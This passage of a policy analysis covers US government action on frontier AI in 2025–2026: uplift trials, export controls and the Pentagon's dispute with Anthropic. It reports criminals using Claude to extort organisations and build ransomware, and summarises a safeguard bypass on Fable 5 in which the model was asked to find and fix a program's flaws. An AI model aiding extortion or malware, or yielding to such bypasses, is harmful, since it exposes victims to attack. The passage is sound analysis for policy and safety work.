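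The length of the task may explain the pattern better. Zhang and colleagues mostly set questions with a known answer, while a plan or a laboratory procedure fails if any one of its steps fails. If a beginner has a 50% chance at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 8%. A trial with 75 people in each group would usually miss that increase, even though the success rate more than doubles. Models could therefore help beginners at every step while the overall result stays close to zero.

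Models may also help trained people more than beginners. Anthropic tested this with Mythos Preview and reported the results in the system card, the technical report published with the model. Biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a procedure for recovering a difficult virus, and graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any of which would make it fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. The groups were tiny, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. Even someone with a perfect procedure would have to do the laboratory work.

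#### What the companies decided

Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and a higher one for models that could help expert teams create new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had passed the lower threshold, and applied strict safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not passed the higher threshold, because experts found the model good at summarising published work but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic made a similar decision in 2025, when its small trials of Claude Opus 4 contributed to stricter protections for that model.

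The American developer Reflection AI ran a trial of its Beam model before publishing the weights in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how ten people without scientific training used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The many zeros give that conclusion some support, since a model can't have raised anyone's score by more than the score they achieved with it. But ten people per group is too few to rule out an occasional success, and a government worried about terrorism cares more about the rare capable person, such as the Kimi user who scored 56, than about the average.

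### Criminal cases

Real crimes show how criminals use models, although there is no control group to measure how much the models helped. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to extort them. Claude helped choose which data to take and worked out how much to demand from each victim, sometimes more than $500,000. Criminals ran similar schemes long before language models existed, but usually in teams, so the model probably helped mainly by letting one person do the work of several.

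AI seems to have mattered more in another case from the same report. A man offered other criminals ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought he could not have written the encryption or the parts that hide from security software without Claude. This is the clearest reported example of uplift in the strict sense, although it rests on Anthropic's reading of his conversations.

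In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking criminal who had used commercial AI models to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The firewalls had weak passwords and were open to the internet, so he didn't need to find new software flaws. When a target had better defences, he usually moved on to an easier one. AI let him attack more targets but apparently added little to his skill. That fits AISI's finding about weakly defended systems and suggests that ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the damage.

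All three cases involve models older than Mythos Preview, so they can't confirm that criminals have used the abilities that the April tests measured. The Russian-speaking hacker who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed. The cases also don't show how common AI-assisted crime is, because a developer can see only what happens on its own service. It gets no logs from criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

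### How serious is a safeguard failure?

Developers try to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. They train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts. Some also limit who can use their strongest models. Anthropic, for instance, has security teams apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic 2026).

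None of these safeguards is perfect, and stricter settings block more legitimate work. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection AI's own test but answers only 81.5% of harmless ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Someone will therefore always be able to report a failure, but its importance depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

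How much a model appears to add for an attacker depends on the baseline. Reflection AI tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on laboratory questions about dangerous human pathogens. Beam scored highest at 61%, about twice the human expert reference score of 31%. An official comparing Beam with human experts has good reason to be alarmed. But the next-best model scored 60.7%, and all 13 beat the experts, so Beam adds almost nothing to what an attacker could get from another free model. Reflection AI used this comparison with other available models, known as marginal risk, when it decided to publish the weights. Anthropic measured the biological uplift of Mythos Preview against the tools available in 2023, a baseline that makes a new model look much more dangerous.

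The same disagreement lay behind the dispute over Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic argued that much weaker models could reproduce the exploit in question. On the marginal view, that makes the failure minor. Anthropic's argument is sound if the technique behind the failure works only for that one harmless demonstration. But if the technique opens up everything the model can do, the right comparison is between the model's full abilities and those of other public models, and the demonstration is little evidence of how they compare. An official who has just received the report can't know how much the technique opens up, and may reasonably assume the worst for a few days.

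Another weakness of marginal risk is that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing. Companies can also cite one another's releases to argue that their own do no harm. The opposite approach, which ignores what is already public, leads to restrictions that heavily burden legitimate users but barely inconvenience attackers.

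How serious a safeguard failure is also depends on when it happens and whether the developer can repair it. In May 2026 a complete failure of Mythos Preview's safeguards would have been serious on either view, because no other model in ExploitBench's standard set-up could take control of Chrome's engine even once. By December the marginal harm from network attacks was probably much smaller, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was free to download. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model after a bad result, as METR points out, but not on weights that people have already downloaded.

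### Why the executive order covers hacking

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, defines covered frontier models by their cyber abilities alone. That fits the evidence at the time. The hacking tests had shown a sudden jump in ability, a foreign government had confirmed much of it, and officials could rerun similar tests on each new model. There was no comparable threshold for biology, because models had already outscored the experts on most written tests, while the laboratory trial had found no significant effect.

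The order's timetable also suits tests of hacking better than laboratory trials. Its early-access period of up to 30 days is long enough to test a model on a set of simulated networks. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of work before its eight weeks in the laboratory, and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, rather than for every release, and using them to check the faster written tests.

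Leaving biology out is harder to justify on grounds of danger. The reassuring laboratory result comes from beginners using mid-2025 models, and METR warns that trials with expert teams, who might gain more, will be much harder to run. A biological attack could also kill far more people than most cyberattacks. If a new trial found that models greatly help people with laboratory work, officials would have a reason to extend the order to biology, but they would still need a test that fits within 30 days.

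## The legal powers available and where they could fail in court

Executive Order 14409 gives officials a way to identify a dangerous model but no new power to stop its release. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but he needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to bind a private company, and the order invokes no statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicted that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing that had no statutory basis. Officials who want to compel a developer must therefore rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

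Testing agreements and informal requests (levels 1 and 2) need no legal power because the company consents. They are also hard to challenge in court, since a company that has agreed to wait has little to sue over. From level 3 up, the government needs a law to act under, and the laws it could use differ in how quickly they can be applied and how much they cover.

| Power | Level it could support | Trigger | Speed | Reach |
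|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | 3 | Commerce finds a risk of diversion to a hostile state's military intelligence | Same day | One company's dealings with foreigners |
| Emergency economic powers | 3 | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Days | Transactions in which foreigners have an interest |
| Entry on the export control list | 4, and part of 5 | Commerce identifies a sensitive technology | Weeks to years | Foreign access to every model that fits the entry |
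| Defense Production Act, reporting | A compulsory version of 1 | The government needs information for national defence | Months | Any company in the industry |
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | 6 | The president finds an order necessary for national defence | Days | Any American supplier |
| Procurement ban | None directly | An agency finds a risk in a supplier | Days | Government contracts |

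### Export controls on models

The June letter to Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Mayer Brown identify two grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)), lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence because an export might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

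Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, and it often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Wilful violations of the act can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that doubts a letter's legality will usually obey it before challenging it.

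Each ground has a weakness. Commerce is supposed to consult other agencies and the public before it identifies an emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House members from each party asked whether Commerce had skipped that step. The military-intelligence regulation covers particular countries, while Commerce's letter covered every foreign person in the world. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency can use an account opened in Canada, and Anthropic's reports of resellers and secret relays would support that claim. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

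It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name one.

#### An engineer, a customer and a download

Suppose the Commerce Department has placed export controls on an American laboratory's model. An Indian engineer on a work visa opens the weights on a server in San Francisco. A customer in Toronto sends prompts to the hosted model. A company in Singapore downloads the weights to its own computers under a private contract.

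| Case | What the foreigner receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Singapore | The weights | Clearly yes |
| Engineer in San Francisco | The weights, inside the United States | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Customer in Toronto | Answers only | Doubtful |

Export controls apply most clearly when a foreign company downloads a model's weights from a laboratory, because the controlled item itself leaves the country. But export rules generally exempt published technology and software, so the government has a weaker legal case if the laboratory releases the weights publicly, even though every foreign company could then download them.

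The engineer comes under the deemed-export rule, which treats letting him see controlled technology in San Francisco as exporting it to India. Permanent residents are exempt. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out the researchers needed to repair a model and would make foreign talent hard to recruit. Commerce seems to have seen the problem. Its second letter, on 26 June, freed Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and explicitly mentioned deemed exports, in a passage quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

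Restricting a customer in Toronto who only uses the model over the internet is harder to defend in court. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or the technology behind it. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when the June letter treated hosted access as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which an answer containing something like working attack code could itself be controlled technology. That would let Commerce restrict dangerous answers. To restrict all answers, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

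Export law is weakest against fake accounts and distillation, the methods foreign users are known to have used. It also does not restrict use by Americans. The June letter cut off domestic customers only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. If developers learn to verify nationality, the same letter would not cut off an American criminal.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

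In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of items subject to export rules. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres outside China, since renting a chip is not an export. The bill was still pending on 30 June, when the law firm Mayer Brown cited it as evidence that Commerce needs more authority to regulate hosted models.

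That evidence is suggestive but not strong, because only one chamber had voted and Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency may already have. If the bill became law, it would fix most of the June letter's weakness on hosted access, though Commerce would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

#### The withdrawn control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the closest the government has come to a standing control on models. It added the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to the export control list, under entry 4E091, but exempted open-weight models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on his return to office, but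 in June 2026 Reddie described 4E091 as an existing but unenforced entry.

Officials could probably revive this control faster than they could write a new one. Unlike the June letter, it would require licences for a whole class of models, but only for sending weights abroad. A company could still sell hosted access to the public.

#### Why the weaknesses might not matter

Companies normally challenge an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or were made without following required procedures. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted plainly outside its statute, but the second argument rarely works, and the Supreme Court called it a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In 2022 the federal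 appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) rejected such an argument from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June letter, arguing that it exceeded Commerce's authority. The controls ended after 18 days, which probably left little for a judge to decide. The government had avoided precedents on encryption by changing its rules before a final ruling, and short orders also prevent them, even if unintentionally. Commerce could send another letter at any time on the same untested legal theory.

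### Production orders, emergency powers and seizure

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to get weapons built during the Korean War, but the act also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden's order of October 2023 used that power to make developers report on their largest training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order before the department finished the rule. Opponents argued that Congress had meant the power for surveys of industry, not continuous supervision of a technology, but no court ruled on that argument.

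The act's stronger power lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions on their use. An order to deliver an existing product quickly would be conventional. It is much less certain that the act lets officials rewrite the terms of sale or make a company train a version it does not offer.

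The act is less suited to keeping a model from the public. It bars the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds the material is scarce and essential to defence. A hosted model that serves millions of people is not scarce in any ordinary sense. The chips it runs on might be, so an order reserving computing power for the military would be easier to defend in court than an order blocking a release.

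The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. A president might use it to cut off hosted access quickly, but Congress added an exception for "information or informational materials" in any format. Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer would argue that it also covers a model's answers. The exception does not protect certain items already under export control, so the government would do better to establish an export control first, though it would then have little need for the emergency law.

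Taking over a laboratory would be harder still. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition some property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. Without a new statute, level 6 would depend mostly on the company's consent, as when the government took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Even with one, the Constitution would require compensation for a seizure, and frontier developers are now among the most valuable companies in the world.

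### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Judges have examined national-security action against a frontier developer most closely in a procurement dispute. The government was acting as a customer, not a regulator, which limits what can be inferred from it about regulation, but the same arguments would come up in a dispute over a model release.

The Pentagon's worry about Anthropic was recent. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain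 risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. These were the first such designations against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

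| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | A broader list that includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

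#### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March and gave her final ruling in August, in the District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To justify the designation, the government relied solely on a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael, dated after the two public announcements. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version themselves.

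Officials' own behaviour also counted against them. Michael emailed Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to defence, not a danger to it. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by seeking to punish a critic in public, and the Fifth by denying the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

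#### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case was pending. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war outweighed one company's financial losses.

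According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the September opinion at length, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Under the court's reading, a supplier is a risk if it may manipulate a product to deny the government some function, and Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version. The lack of a "kill switch" did not rule out that risk, because the Pentagon could not keep using an old model forever. The majority also found that any failure to give early notice did no harm, because Anthropic later received the supporting material, responded and lost.

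On free speech, Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", which appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", means deliberate and deceptive subversion. She argued that Congress did not have in mind a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

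The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Lin was also ruling on the two public announcements, which included insults and a boycott, and on a statute that requires an adversary. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading of that statute. But the courts do disagree about the motive behind the designations. What officials wrote at the time favors Lin's view, since Michael's memorandum listed hostility "through the press" among its reasons. The D.C. Circuit's view also has some merit, because the dispute would not have existed without the refused term.

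Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

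The September ruling gives the government no authority to stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else. It may still affect other frontier developers, because they all shape their models through training and so, on the majority's reading, could receive the same label. A company with large defence contracts would then hesitate to refuse a nominally voluntary test or a request to delay a launch.

### Constitutional objections

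#### Free speech

A developer could argue that a model's weights and answers are speech, and that an order to withhold them is therefore a prior restraint. The *Bernstein* rulings on source code support this argument, but the appeals court's opinion never became binding, and programmers can't read weights as they can source code. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

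The government would reply that it is restricting what a model does, such as breaking into a computer, and not what people think. It could also cite two Supreme Court decisions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful expert advice to terrorist groups, and in January 2025 it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. These arguments would probably succeed in defending restrictions on a hosted model that writes working attacks. They are much weaker for stopping a scientist from publishing a paper on training methods, which level 5 might involve.

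A retaliation claim doesn't depend on whether a model's output is speech. Anthropic won in California because the government had punished it for its criticism. Under Lin's approach, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive, officials have to prove that they would have acted the same way without it. Anthropic would have a harder time using this test against the June export letter. It could point out that Hegseth celebrated the letter, and that Rozenshtein reported the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But Commerce acted after another company reported a jailbreak, asked OpenAI for restraint within weeks and lifted the controls after a technical fix, which gives the government a better record to defend than it had in California, where it relied on a four-page memorandum written after the punishment.

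#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a right to. Officials reply that they can't wait for a hearing when a model is dangerous. Lin found no real urgency in the Pentagon's case, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing after the government had acted. The government would have a stronger argument for urgency if it issued an export order the day after a jailbreak report than it had in a contract dispute that had run for months, but that argument would weaken with every week the order stayed in force.

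Secret evidence is a more lasting problem. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), which involved a Chinese-owned company with wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must let a company see and rebut the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order against it, even when the order concerns national security. If the government turned the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 into a condition for release, a developer could demand at least the unclassified test results, but would probably not get the threshold itself.

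#### Major questions

The Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency uses an old or vague law to make a decision of vast economic and political significance. It applied this "major questions" doctrine to climate rules for power stations in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). An 18-day order against two models might be too small to trigger the doctrine. A standing licence requirement for every frontier model would be an obvious candidate for it, because the requirement would rest on a 2018 export law that was not written with chatbots in mind.

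The government would answer that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security, where Congress usually means to grant broad powers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine in that area. In February 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the emergency powers act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. Three of the six in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary reading of the statute. A developer could therefore win a majority even if the justices disagreed about the doctrine, but it would first have to overcome the limits on judicial review of export decisions.

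These objections apply most strongly to levels 4 and 5. A single order can end before a court rules on it, but a permanent system gives companies time to sue and something definite to challenge. If officials want standing approval to survive in court, they have a strong legal reason to ask Congress to authorize it.

### Chip controls

Export controls on advanced chips avoid most of these difficulties. Chips are physical objects, so nobody disputes that shipping them to China is an export, and selling hardware is not speech. Commerce published the main rules in October 2022, with technical limits that a manufacturer can check, and has revised them several times. These rules are also exempt from ordinary judicial review, but they depend less on that exemption.

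The government's strong legal authority over chip exports has not kept its policy steady. In August 2025 the administration agreed to license sales of some weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, although the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. The companies that paid were the obvious ones to sue, but had reason not to because they wanted the sales.

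Commerce tightened the controls again in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

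## From a hands-off policy to an export order, January 2025 to July 2026

The administration spent its first year removing federal oversight of AI, then used export law against Anthropic. Its policy on frontier models reversed in just over nine weeks, between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June. Officials and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened in the final days, and most of the detail comes from people on both sides who spoke to reporters anonymously.

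### Deregulation

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after rescinding Biden's order on AI safety. The new order directed officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). A few weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that success in AI would go to those who built it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race, mainly with China, and called for an end to "unnecessary regulatory barriers". That month Trump also created a programme to sell allies ready-made packages of American computing infrastructure, tools and models (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Less than a year later, Commerce restricted foreign access to American models.

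Even under its hands-off policy, the government kept export controls on chips, and CAISI continued its voluntary tests with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the government gave up the safety-test results that developers had to report under Biden's order when it rescinded that order, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out. When Amazon found a weakness in Fable 5 in June 2026, its chief executive phoned the Treasury secretary about it.

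### The reaction to Mythos

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the first senior officials to raise the alarm about Mythos Preview, which he feared attackers could use against the financial system. He and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reopened talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The Pentagon had blacklisted the company only weeks earlier. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the blacklist.

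The NSA may have had a more direct reason for concern. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems "in hours" during an authorised test, according to TechSpot, citing The Economist. Warner was recounting a private remark, so the details may be wrong.

In early May, Commerce extended its voluntary testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was also weighing a stronger measure, an executive order giving the government a formal role in vetting new models, and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see models first, without the power to block them. The companies cooperated, partly to avoid harsher measures.

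Officials also wanted a say in who could use Mythos. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government, concerned about a shortage of computing power, opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the model to more companies. That concern was unrelated to keeping the model from an enemy.

Trump postponed the order, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and a few weeks later the White House replaced the stronger version with a slimmed-down text, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts. Trump's adviser David Sacks had made sure the new text avoided licensing. He regarded licensing as "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

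### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its longest section, on defence, gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian computer systems. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

The section on frontier models, which the Federal Register prints in under a page, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things. They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

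1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

Officials consult the Commerce secretary on the section as a whole, through the head of NIST, but he has no named role in deciding the threshold. Yet his department was the one that acted against Anthropic ten days later.

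The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing did not prevent that, because it applies only to the section on frontier models. Another clause, standard in executive orders, preserves each department's existing legal authority, which for Commerce included export controls. The order also contains no procedure for a model found to be dangerous in testing or after release. When that problem arose with Fable 5, the classified threshold and the voluntary framework were still up to seven weeks away.

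Three days after the order, Trump issued the memorandum NSPM-11, which mostly concerns the government's own use of AI. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure no company can disable a system they depend on. Just Security observed that the export order soon made Anthropic disable systems that allied governments depended on, which the memorandum forbids any supplier to do to the United States.

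### The quarrel over access to Mythos

Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were due to receive Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives this account, drawing partly on The Washington Post. Other reports named the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

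The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point, a couple of weeks before it imposed them. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company withdrew the Korean firm's access without needing a threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* took this to mean that the order was ready before Amazon found anything, but noted that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post. A story that traces the dispute to Anthropic's own conduct suits Amazon, but the White House also told Axios about the earlier threat, so the story probably doesn't depend on the Post alone.

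### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic says the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat them. Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. One source close to the company said the government had explicitly approved it, while another said only that officials had been told several times and did not object. Not objecting is much weaker than approving, especially if officials thought they had no power to stop the launch.

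Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about it. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he did so during a scheduled call about something else, and that officials then referred him to Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, were told that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

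On Friday morning Bessent, Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. They wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Officials said they could not reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called that "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request, which came around noon.

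The two sides describe the next few hours differently. A White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to a Politico report quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., demanded that it take both models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Both accounts can be largely true. A 90-minute deadline would have expired at about 2.30, but the letter did not arrive until 5.21, so officials seem to have let the deadline pass while they kept trying to persuade Amodei. He held three calls with about half a dozen officials and argued that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards.

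Sacks later said that Amodei dismissed the problem and refused to fix it, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Both sides agree that Amodei did not withdraw the model when officials asked.

#### Why a ban on foreign users stopped everyone

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no specific reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did mention a general risk that the models could be diverted to hostile military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

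The letter left American customers free to use the models, but Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

This appears to have been deliberate rather than a drafting mistake by officials who didn't know how hosted models work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued at the time that officials intended it and used export law because it was the tool they had. A US official later told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the order would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The official also said that Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction. In effect, the government used an export law to recall a product from the domestic market, and the legal doubts about the letter stem largely from that mismatch.

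#### How serious the flaw was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models could do the same.

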